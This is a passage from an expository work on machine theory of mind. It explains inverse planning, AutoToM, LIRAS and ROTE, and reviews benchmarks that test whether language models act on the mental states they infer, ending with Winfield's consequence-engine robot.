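### A price in steps

Of the six requirements, a single inverse-planning calculation supplies what the other agent sees, believes and aims at. The fourth requirement is to know how good or bad each outcome is for the other agent. The food-truck model gives a number for this, which ToMCAT's positive, negative and zero labels do not. In the 2011 version, each step subtracts 1 from the student's total and each truck is worth between −20 and 100, so the student would walk up to 40 steps to reach a truck worth 40.

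The model infers how much someone values an object from the number of steps they take to reach it, and it assumes that a step takes everyone the same effort. Suppose Ruth has a bad hip and crosses the kitchen to fetch her mother's cup. Ten steps may take her as much effort as fifty take her neighbour, in which case the model will underestimate how much she values the cup.

Softmax adds a further ambiguity, because doubling all the rewards and costs while halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Someone who cares a great deal but acts carelessly therefore looks just like someone who cares half as much and acts carefully. Armstrong and Mindermann regard rescaling a reward function as harmless because it preserves the order of a person's preferences. This is true when only one person matters, but following the golden rule can mean weighing one person's loss against another's gain. Hare's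 equal weighing of preferences needs a common unit, which neither person's movements provide.

Desires inferred this way also don't reflect what happens to the agent afterward. In the food-truck model, all rewards and costs stop once the student has eaten, so the observer's estimate of his desires is the same whether he enjoyed his lunch or spent the afternoon ill. When he turns back from the Lebanese truck, the observer can work out how much further he would have walked for Mexican food, but that distance doesn't measure his disappointment.

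Like ToMnet, inverse planning cannot infer wants that never affect behaviour. Ruth has made no effort to protect the cup from the dishwasher, so the posterior for how much she values it equals the prior, which comes from the designers' assumptions about how much people value their cups.

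## AutoToM and its relatives: inverse planning run by language models

Baker and colleagues had to build their food-truck model by hand. They listed what the student might want, chose variables for his beliefs and percepts, and wrote a planner to predict how a hungry person would walk around that campus. None of this helps to model a woman looking for her keys, so a new kind of scene has usually required a new program.

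Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, so they contain some information about everyday things such as florists, keys and lunch. Several research groups have therefore tried using them for the parts of inverse planning that cognitive scientists used to do by hand. The resulting systems differ mainly in how much of the calculation the language model does.

### AutoToM's loop

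*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) left nearly all of it to the language model, which was GPT-4o in the main experiments. In one example, a florist named Kavya sees a batch of fresh roses in her shop. Without her knowledge, a monkey sneaks in and nibbles the petals. Kavya then starts arranging a bouquet. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh or damaged.

AutoToM first has the language model read the story and list the observable facts on a timeline: the state of the world and what people did and said. The language model also identifies whose mind the question is about. It then proposes the smallest agent model that might answer the question. For Kavya, this model covers only the last time step and contains the state of the roses, what she observes and what she believes.

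Next, the language model generates a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as "Kavya sees that the petals are damaged". AutoToM discards those that the language model rates as very unlikely. The language model then estimates every conditional probability in the agent model, for example how likely Kavya is to notice the damage if there is any. A program then multiplies the probabilities and sums over the hidden variables that the question isn't about to get a posterior, using the same inversion as in the food-truck model.

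For Kavya, the first attempt gave each answer a probability of 0.50, because nothing in the model indicated whether she had noticed the damage. AutoToM then added her action and her goal. Suppose the language model estimates that a florist who wants a beautiful bouquet would start arranging the roses with probability 0.9 if she thought they were fresh and 0.05 if she thought they were damaged. The posterior for "fresh" becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

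If no further variable helps, AutoToM adds the previous time step and repeats the process there. It can add variables for goals, beliefs, observations and, for questions such as what Anne thinks Sally believes, one person's beliefs about another's mind. These variables come from established models of decision-making. AutoToM can combine them freely, but it cannot invent a new kind, such as mood.

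### What it costs to add a variable

AutoToM decides whether to extend an agent model by calculating its utility:

U = −H − α × (number of hidden mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty in nats. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …). It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The weight α is the penalty for each variable.

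Suppose a robot moved Ruth's half-full cup from the table to a shelf while she was next door. She comes back and walks to the table, either because she wants her tea or because she wants to sit down. The language model starts with 0.95 on the tea. It is sure that someone who wanted to sit would walk to the table, and it gives a probability of only 0.035 that someone who wanted tea from the shelf would do so. If the agent model has no variable for Ruth's beliefs, the posterior for the tea is

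(0.95 × 0.035) / (0.95 × 0.035 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.40

and the posterior for sitting down is 0.60. Now AutoToM tries adding a belief variable. Ruth did not see the robot move the cup, so she still believes it is on the table and would walk there whichever of the two she wanted. Her walk is then no evidence against the tea, and the posterior goes back to 0.95.

The entropy of a 0.60/0.40 posterior is 0.673, and that of a 0.95/0.05 posterior is 0.199. The belief variable therefore reduces the entropy by 0.474, and AutoToM keeps it if the penalty for adding it is smaller than that. In Kavya's example, the two hidden variables of the first model have a combined penalty of 0.04, or 0.02 each, so AutoToM would keep the belief variable. A variable that only moved the posterior from 0.60 to 0.62 would reduce the entropy by 0.009, so AutoToM would leave it out.

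AutoToM accepts an answer once the utility reaches a threshold. In Kavya's example the threshold was −0.693, which is the utility when two answers are equally likely and there is no penalty for variables. The first model scored −0.733 and failed. But the test is lenient, since with the same two variables AutoToM would have stopped once one answer reached a probability of about 64%.

### AutoToM against plain and reasoning models

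Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions. ToMi uses stories like the Sally-Anne task, and BigToM uses everyday stories like Kavya's. MMToM-QA has very long descriptions of what people do, drawn from video and text. MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM ask what one person believes about another's mind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, as reported in Papernotes' *AutoToM*, an unsigned online summary. The middle three models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

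| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | AutoToM with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 77.0 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| BigToM | 82.4 | 86.9 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 86.9 |
| MMToM-QA | 44.0 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 83.0 |
| MuMA-ToM | 63.6 | 70.0 | 82.6 | 63.4 | 81.4 |
| Hi-ToM | 50.0 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 56.5 | 72.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 73.9 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 82.4 |

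The GPT-4o and AutoToM figures match those in the paper's first version, from February 2025, except for AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA, which was 75.5% in that version. In the conference version's abstract, Zhang and colleagues also state that AutoToM outperforms large reasoning models.

AutoToM raised GPT-4o's average by 19 points, which is strong evidence that the explicit structure helped that model. Its advantage over the reasoning models depends much more on a single test, MMToM-QA. On each of the other four tests, at least one reasoning model matched or beat AutoToM, and without MMToM-QA its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shrinks from about eight points to three. AutoToM's main strength seems to be keeping track of long descriptions. It was also more consistent than the reasoning models, each of which did badly on at least one test.

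In the first version, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. When AutoToM kept the unlikely hypotheses, it was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens, the units of text that determine what a language model costs to run. When it considered only the last time step, it missed crucial details and its accuracy fell sharply. Including every time step also reduced accuracy, because the irrelevant ones were distracting, and increased the cost. A version that always modelled the agent as a POMDP did well on MMToM-QA, which suits that model, but poorly elsewhere. Agent models specified by hand scored 82.7% on average, against 80.9% for AutoToM's own, so automating this step reduced accuracy only slightly.

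More specialised programs can outscore AutoToM on tests that suit them. SymbolicToM, which tracks characters' beliefs in a graph, scored 98.6% on ToMi but does not apply to the other tests. AutoToM also needs many language model calls for each question, which Zhang and colleagues name as a limitation.

The comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger systems have appeared since. Wizwand's collection of benchmark results, *theory of mind reasoning*, lists UserHarness at 98.5% on MMToM-QA and 95.9% on MuMA-ToM. Newer language models have also improved when they answer unaided. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that the best of them now score above 60 on a strict test where GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and people score 87.5. Papernotes reports that AutoToM also improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash and two other models from 2025, but the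 newest models may not gain as much.

### LIRAS writes the model and leaves the inference to a planner

AutoToM relies on a language model to estimate how likely Ruth's walk is, without a classical planner to work out how many steps she would save by going straight to the shelf. LIRAS, introduced in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the planner. It uses a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write a symbolic description of a scene and the agent in it, and a conventional inverse planner then does the inference.

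The vision-language model first reads the instructions and writes the rules of the environment in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. One rule might be that an agent next to a locked door can open it with a key of the same colour. The model then lists what is unknown about the agent, such as its possible goals, its beliefs, the rewards it attaches to things, and the costs of its actions. If the agent can see everything, the model leaves beliefs out. It then reads the pictures one grid cell at a time, and the program works out each action by comparing consecutive pictures. Finally, the inverse planner calculates the posterior, assuming a softmax agent like the one in the food-truck model.

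Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS on the original food-truck scenes and on a task in which an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain and may pick up care packages. They also used the game of keys, locked doors and gems from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' work, with new rules in some versions. The table shows correlations with people's judgments. In the "without planner" column, Gemini received the same symbolic description but estimated the answers itself.

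| What people judged | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 | LIRAS without planner | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems: each key opens one door | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems: keys can be reused | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
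| Gems: two players | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The third and fourth columns show what the planner contributes. Gemini could write a usable model of the food-truck scene, but its own estimates from that model were almost unrelated to people's answers. OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, did far better without a planner and slightly outperformed LIRAS in two of these rows, though it was less consistent. The handwritten food-truck model reached 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on a slightly smaller set of scenes. LIRAS was somewhat less accurate on desires, but it didn't require anyone to program the campus by hand.

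The version with reusable keys shows how a sentence of instructions can change an inference. An agent walks up and then turns right, toward a blue key in the top corner. If each key opens only one door, people conclude that the agent probably wants gem B, because it would have fetched a closer key on the left for any other gem. When the instructions say that keys can be reused, the corner key can open both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS changed its answer in the same way, but the language models answering alone still favoured B.

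Across all five versions of the gem game, LIRAS agreed with people about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other. As with the food trucks, this measures agreement with people, not accuracy. LIRAS works only on grids, and its instructions must list the possible actions and state rules that people take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

The researchers tested AutoToM on the same scenes by first having a vision-language model describe the pictures in words. The descriptions were so often wrong or incomplete that AutoToM had no reliable input.

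The astronaut task also partly addresses a problem with the food-truck model, which assumed that a step takes everyone the same effort. LIRAS can treat effort as unknown and infer it along with the rewards. If Ruth repeatedly took a longer route to avoid two stairs, it could infer that stairs are hard for her, and would then infer a stronger desire to fetch her mother's cup if she climbed them to get it. Her effort and her neighbour's would still not be measured in a common unit.

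### Small models that specialise in likelihoods

A third design is meant to improve the language model's probabilities. The Bayesian planner that Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues introduced in 2025 answers questions about video and text by updating, step by step, the probabilities of hypotheses about what a person wants and believes. Each update requires the likelihood of the person's action under a given hypothesis. The researchers trained small language models to estimate these likelihoods and used them to steer a much larger language model with more world knowledge.

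A common way to steer a large model like this is to multiply its probabilities by the ratio of a small model's probabilities after training to those before. For example, a large model might give equal odds that a person looking for a mug will open the fridge or the cupboard. If training moved the small model from even odds to 0.8 for the cupboard, the ratios are 1.6 for the cupboard and 0.4 for the fridge, and the large model's estimate also moves to 0.8. If the large model had already favoured the cupboard, its estimate would end up above 0.8, because the method keeps what the large model already knew.

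Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues report a 4.6% improvement in accuracy over the best earlier methods, including on kinds of scenes new to the system. Their method needs training examples with known answers, whereas AutoToM needs no training. This is a sensible trade if likelihoods are the weak point, and they may well be, since a small error in one can change AutoToM's answer.

### ROTE predicts people with short programs

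*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha and colleagues, 2025) predicts behaviour without modelling beliefs or goals. It assumes that much of everyday life follows routines, such as waiting for a green light and then going. Its algorithm, ROTE, has a language model write several short programs that might have produced the behaviour seen so far, then weighs them using Bayes' rule. In tests in gridworlds and a large household simulator, ROTE predicted the behaviour of people and AI agents from few observations. It was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods, which included networks trained to imitate the agents and language models asked directly for predictions.

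Suppose a robot meets a man in a narrow corridor every morning, and he steps aside each time. Two programs might explain his behaviour, "if the robot comes close, step aside" and "keep walking". If the first predicts what he does with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.2, three mornings of evidence favour the first by a factor of 107. The robot can now predict that he will step aside, and can use that prediction to plan a route straight through the place where he is walking.

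He may step aside because he is polite, because he does not care which side he walks on, or because the robot frightens him. The same program fits all three cases, and nothing in it would be different if he were frightened. This gives the robot little basis for applying the golden rule. If it put itself in his place and ran his program, it would learn that it would step aside too, but not whether it would mind. An inverse planner might not discover his fear either, but it would at least count the detour as a disadvantage to him.

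Such a prediction is still useful to a robot that gets its concern for people from somewhere else. Ruth's routine might be "go back to the table and finish the tea; if the cup is gone, search the kitchen". With that program and a rule against sending people on searches, the robot would leave the cup alone. But its designers would have to supply the rule, because nothing in the program marks searching as worse than drinking tea. The approach suits the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the golden rule, in which people comply by following known conventions. But the robot would still lack the fourth requirement, knowing how good or bad an outcome is for the other person.

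### Confident answers from the wrong model

AutoToM's utility rewards certainty, and an agent model can be certain and wrong. Go back to Ruth walking to the empty table, and change one number. Suppose the language model estimates the probability that someone who wanted tea from the shelf would walk to the table at 0.001 instead of 0.035. Both figures are reasonable ways to put "hardly ever" into a number. Without a belief variable, the posterior for the tea is now

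(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.02

so AutoToM is 98% sure that Ruth wants to sit down. The entropy is only 0.093, which is well within the threshold, and AutoToM stops there without considering what she believes. Even if it did try the belief variable, it would reject it, because the correct answer of 0.95 for the tea has an entropy of 0.199 and so a lower utility.

Bayesian statisticians would normally compare the two agent models by how well they predicted what Ruth did. The model without beliefs gave her walk to the table a probability of 0.051, and the model with beliefs gave it a probability of 1. This favours the second model by about 20 to 1, and the low probability under the first would indicate that it was missing something. AutoToM's utility has no term for how well a model predicts the agent's behaviour.

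Errors also compound when a question covers many steps. If the language model overstates how strongly each action favours one hypothesis by a factor of two, the odds are wrong by a factor of 32 after five actions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's estimates can be inaccurate, especially when several hypotheses are similar. But they also report in the conference version that AutoToM's degrees of confidence resemble people's, which suggests that errors as large as the one about Ruth are not typical, at least in stories like those in the tests.

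LIRAS avoids arithmetic errors, but it depends on a single written model for each scene. It discards code that fails to run and has the vision-language model try again. It has no such check for code that runs but describes the wrong rules, so the planner will calculate a precise posterior from those rules.

### Hypotheses that nobody proposed

A posterior divides all the probability among the hypotheses being considered. If Ruth went to the table because she had left her glasses there, but the language model proposed only that she wanted the tea or the chair, those two hypotheses would still share 100% of the probability. Estimating the likelihoods more carefully would not reveal the mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and sometimes fails to recognize that a variable matters.

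The tests make this problem look smaller than it is. Kavya's question came with its two possible answers, and AutoToM uses the question to guide its hypotheses, but a robot in a kitchen gets no such list. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Kim, Sclar and colleagues, describes ThoughtTracing, a method better suited to this situation. It generates hypotheses about what an agent is thinking and weights them by what it observes, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' observer did with goals and partial plans. A designer could also add a "something else" hypothesis that gives any action a modest probability, so that behaviour that fits none of the proposals would lower the robot's confidence instead of raising it.

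Unlike the classical planners, which had only their designers' assumptions about the value of Ruth's mother's cup, a language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about dead parents and the things they leave behind. If told that the cup belonged to Ruth's mother, it could propose that Ruth would be upset to lose it, and give that a high prior without having seen her do anything.

None of these systems makes much use of this knowledge. AutoToM's variables cover what a person perceives, believes and aims at, but not how good or bad an outcome she never thought about would be for her. LIRAS does represent rewards, but it starts by treating all the values it considers as equally likely. A prior drawn from other people's writing describes people in general, so it could be wrong about Ruth, who may have disliked her mother and keep the cup only because it is the right size.

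## Language models tested on whether they act on what they infer

AutoToM uses a language model to supply probabilities and a separate program to do the inference. Language models can also answer questions about people's minds on their own, and this is now the most common way to use a machine to answer them. Nobody designed them for it, but so much of their training text is about what people think and want that they can usually predict where Sally will look for her marble. A robot or software agent that runs on a language model also has to act on the answer.

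### Altered stories

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve false-belief stories. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman, who had helped build the model of helpers and hinderers, showed that GPT-3 passed the usual stories but failed when he made changes that seem trivial to people, such as putting the object in a transparent container.

Ullman's stories have been public since then, so newer models may have seen them in training. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn therefore wrote 14 new questions based on the same kinds of alteration for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a version of Claude that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. All of them solved the basic Sally-Anne stories. On ten of the altered questions, Claude scored 10 points with reasoning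 and 7 without, and the other three scored between 8.5 and 9.

In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake now believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, rather than giving them a new kind of theory of mind.

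Every model failed the other four questions, although GPT-5 earned half credit on two. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Because the flower is on the suitcase, not inside it, Adu should see it when he comes back. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models cannot picture the scene. Another possibility is that they recognise the plot and give its usual answer.

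Some older results, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce from the ThoughtTracing paper, support the second explanation. On a reworded set of Sally-Anne-style stories, OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered all the questions about characters with false beliefs, but only 36% of those about characters with true beliefs. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, did better on true beliefs (80.5%) than on false ones (38.5%). A robot that made o1-preview's errors would tend to assume that Ruth does not know where her cup is, even if she had watched the robot move it.

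De Haan and colleagues used few questions and no human participants, so their scores are only a rough guide. Their results still show that a model can correctly identify a character's false belief for reasons that have little to do with what the character saw.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

All these tests measure what a model answers. In a 2025 position paper arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken, Matthew Riemer and colleagues called what such tests measure literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do. They distinguished it from functional theory of mind, the ability to use that prediction to choose one's own actions well. They found that many openly available models predicted their partners well but responded to them badly, even when the partner followed a very simple policy.

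Suppose a model plays rock, paper, scissors against a partner who plays rock 80% of the time and each of the other moves 10% of the time. A win scores 1 point and a loss loses 1 point. A model that predicts "rock" every round is right 80% of the time, the best possible accuracy, but it benefits from the prediction only if it plays paper, which scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points a round on average. If it picks its moves at random, it averages 0, so over 100 rounds it scores an average of 70 points fewer than it could have, even though its literal theory of mind is as good as possible.

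When psychologists give a child the Sally-Anne test, they assume that a child who knows where Sally will look could also use this knowledge, for instance to help or trick her. A language model can give the right answer and still fail to act on it, because the answer and the action are responses to different prompts. Testing for functional theory of mind therefore means putting the model in a situation where it has to act.

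### A household with few messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of agents in a simulated 3D house. Usually three agents share a task, such as putting objects in the right places. Each knows something the others do not, cannot enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. A run counts as a success if everything is in the right place at the end. Each agent then answers questions about what another agent knows, such as whether it thinks the fridge is open. The same task therefore gives a functional score, from the outcome, and a literal score, from the answers.

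In one task, a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43. Only one agent knew this, and it could not enter the kitchen, where the cabinet was. That agent spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Meanwhile, a second agent guessed cabinet 40 and used its message to send a third agent there with the frame. The first agent sent the right number only when the episode was nearly over.

The models in the study ranged from o3 to GPT-5.4. For each model, the table shows the average percentage of runs in which it succeeded at the task ("acts") and the average percentage in which it answered the belief questions correctly ("reports"). The averages in the last row are calculated from the other rows.

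| Model | Standard tasks: acts | Standard tasks: reports | Hard tasks: acts | Hard tasks: reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
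| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

Juneja and colleagues ran each task three times, and their main result is that no model succeeded at any hard task all three times. This would be likely even for a model that succeeds in 5% of its runs, because it would get three successes in a row on only about one task in 8,000, and the percentages suggest that only about 40 tasks of each kind were scored.

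On the hard tasks, the models were much better at reporting what they inferred than at acting on it. On the standard tasks there was no gap on average, and five of the seven models acted at least as well as they reported. Functional scores, which measure acting, were lower on the hard tasks than on the standard ones, but literal scores, which measure reporting, were more than twice as high, so the hard tasks probably had easier belief questions.

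Juneja and colleagues also made the tasks in a way that lowered the functional scores. A coding agent wrote the tasks using earlier ones as examples, and for the hard set, 90% of the examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed. According to an appendix, the pipeline normally accepted a task only if the target model failed it when agents had private information and succeeded when every agent knew everything. This makes the benchmark good at finding weaknesses, but the scores are weak evidence of how often models would fail in an ordinary household. There is also no human baseline.

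Still, requiring a model to succeed with full information largely rules out the explanation that the agents failed because they could not find the kitchen or pick up a frame. Juneja and colleagues also read 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems with who knew what. Agents withheld facts that others needed, asked partners to go into rooms they could not enter, or spent their last message on something trivial.

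### What the models know when they answer correctly

A model that correctly answers a question about someone's beliefs may still have a poor picture of who knows what. In *OmniToM* (2026), Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues asked models to list all the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories, then to label beliefs from a reference list by features such as whether they were true and who shared them.

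Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at listing beliefs, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous beliefs, but it answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the same stories correctly. Models were better at listing the facts of a story than at working out which character knew them. When they labelled beliefs, they scored 56% to 75% on deciding who had access to the information, which was among their lowest scores. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was absent.

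Models that were good at listing beliefs were not always good at answering the questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B was second best at listing beliefs and the worst of nine at answering the questions. The absolute scores depend on the method, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 judged the matches. When Llama 3.3 70B judged them instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, though the ranking stayed much the same. Bawatneh and colleagues do not report how well people do on the full set.

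An agent in the simulated house might answer a question about the fridge correctly and still lack some of the information it needed to decide whom to tell. It also answers at the end of the episode, after seeing every message, and may not have known the answer at turn 4, when it would have been useful.

One way around this problem is to give the model the correct mental states and see what it does with them. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations from counselling, emotional support and requests for donations to charity. In the first task, models read part of a conversation and chose the right description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust from four options. In the second, they received only the correct descriptions, without the conversation, and chose which of four continuations followed. The table gives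 the percentage of correct answers for the counselling conversations, where guessing would score 25%.

| Who answered | Infers mental states | Picks the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 5.9 |
| Lay participants | 32.3 | not tested |
| Two experts | not tested | 100 and 80 |

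Most of the 14 models did well at the first task and were near or below chance at the second. The experts, one of whom was a co-author, answered only 20 questions, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on the same 20. The lay participants' score of 32% is odd, because ordinary people should do better at working out what someone in a conversation wants. Either they were not paying much attention or the questions are further from everyday understanding than they seem.

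GPT-4.1's score of 5.9% is also odd, because random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right. The model must have favoured particular wrong answers. GPT-4o wrote the wrong continuations to closely resemble the right one, and when Yadav and colleagues replaced them with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's score rose from 14.7% to 94.9%. They interpret this as a sign that models recognise the topic but cannot tell which continuation fits a person's state of mind. It could also be that the right answers, which come from real people, are messier than the invented ones, and that models tend to choose tidier text.

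Gemini 3 Pro's success shows that a language model can do the task. Gemini's written reasoning, with references to the lettered options masked, raised a small Mistral model's score from 5.9% to 60%, while GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. The masked text still discussed the options and ruled them out, so some of the gain may come from giving away the answer.

DialToM calls the second task functional, but a model that picks a continuation is still predicting what other people will do, which is closer to literal theory of mind by Riemer and colleagues' definition. DialToM shows that a correct description of a person's mental state does not guarantee a correct prediction, a step that comes before any action.

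### Asking for the action outright

One objection to many of these tests is that nobody told the model to use what it knew. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by prompting models, with worked examples, to give beliefs, an intention, a decision and a list of actions. The models played a household robot and watched videos of simulated homes. In one scenario, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, and David moves it to the fridge. When Alice comes back and walks around, the robot should conclude that she is looking for the apple in the wrong place and bring it to her.

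On the actions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.1 out of 100 and GPT-4o 1.8, compared with 19.4 for nine trained human participants. A small model that the researchers trained on their own examples scored 11.8.

The human score is low because the scale measures how far a list of actions overlaps with a single list written by an annotator. For Alice's apple, that list is to walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice. A robot that walks to the fridge, opens it, grabs the apple and gives it to Alice has fully met her need. But if the measure compares whole actions, only two of the four match, and the plan scores 45. A robot that told her where the apple was would score 0. The comparison with people is still informative because they were scored on the same scale, but a score of 2 does not mean that the robot would help in only 2% of cases.

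The models often made mistakes before they reached the action. In a scene where a man in a wheelchair could not reach a cup, GPT-4o thought he wanted to open the fridge. GPT-4o's descriptions of people's beliefs also matched the annotators' less closely than the human participants' did, scoring 39 against 62 on a measure of similarity in meaning. So MindPower shows that the models fail to help, but only some of those failures can be failures to act on a correct belief.

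Writing the beliefs down first helped GPT-4o a little. Its share of correct actions was 2.9% when it did so under set headings, 0.8% when it went straight to its decision and actions, and 0.9% when it reasoned step by step without the headings. With numbers this small, the effect may not be reliable.

### Artefact, ignorance or failure to act

There is good evidence of a gap between predicting and responding, but its size depends heavily on the test. There is hardly any gap on average on EnactToM's standard tasks, but a very large one on its hard tasks. Part of that difference comes from selecting tasks that models fail. Test artefacts cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the models that didn't relay the cabinet number could do the same kind of task when they had all the facts.

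Juneja and colleagues normally rejected tasks in which an agent's private information included advice on how to coordinate, such as "ask agent 1 to open the fridge and tell agent 2". When they relaxed this rule, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. This suggests that much of the agents' difficulty lies in noticing that someone else needs to know something and deciding to tell them.

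That result does not show whether the agents ignored correct beliefs or formed them only when questioned at the end. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by asking the agents the belief question mid-task, just before the choice that depends on it. If they answered correctly but still acted as badly as before, they would be failing to use the belief. If being asked made them act better, they probably had not formed the belief until then. None of these four benchmarks includes that comparison.

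The two failures also need different fixes. If an agent forms a belief only when asked, a designer could have it ask itself, before each action, what the others know. MindPower's fixed headings work roughly this way. If an agent has the right belief but ignores it, an extra question would not help much, and the designer would have to change how the agent chooses, for example through training.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4 and others from the same period, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Gemini 3 Pro did well at a task on which other strong models scored below chance, so the gap may not be permanent. Yadav and colleagues note that Google withdrew that preview version in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the test on it.

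### Using a belief well for whom

A perfect score for functional theory of mind would not mean that a model follows the golden rule, because the score measures how well the model's actions serve its task. Some agents in EnactToM had private goals, such as keeping the fridge closed when the group wanted it open. One such agent told the others about the conflict in its first message. Juneja and colleagues count this as a failure of theory of mind because it gave the others a chance to block the private goal, but from the others' position it was considerate.

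MindPower comes closer to the golden rule because the robot's job is to help. But, as with Leonardo, the designers set that aim. Zhang and colleagues wrote in their prompt that the robot's desire must always be to help the person in front of it.

The golden rule's sixth requirement is an effect on what the agent does. A robot still doesn't meet this requirement if it can say where Ruth thinks her cup is but keeps wiping the counter while she searches the kitchen for it.

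## Winfield's robots: simulating the other before acting

For a language model, answering a question about Ruth and acting on the answer are separate steps. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that combine prediction and choice in one calculation. The robot predicts what each of its possible actions would lead to, for itself and for others, and picks an action by comparing the predictions. Its model of the other agent is much cruder than a language model's. In most of the experiments, it assumes little more than that the other agent will keep moving in a straight line.

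### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot a simulator containing a model of itself, its surroundings and any other moving agent. They call this a consequence engine. The robot's ordinary controller can drive and avoid obstacles without it. The engine runs alongside the controller and repeats these steps:

1. It copies the current positions and headings of the robot and the other agents into the simulator.
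2. It simulates one of the robot's possible next actions and what then happens to everyone.
3. It gives the result a danger score for the robot and another for each other agent.
4. When it has tested every action, it passes the scores to the controller, which chooses.

In the paper's example, a robot and a person are both moving toward a hole. Falling in scores 10, a low-speed collision scores 4, and a safe outcome scores 0.

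| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, so the robot turns right and bumps into the person. Winfield and colleagues compare this to the first law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let a human come to harm.

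If the person's scores differ between actions, the rule ignores the robot's scores. If one action left the person at 4 and the robot at 0, and another left the person at 3 and the robot at 10, the robot would destroy itself to raise the person's score by one point. In Ullman and colleagues' model of a helper, this is in effect an infinite weight ρ on the other agent's outcome.

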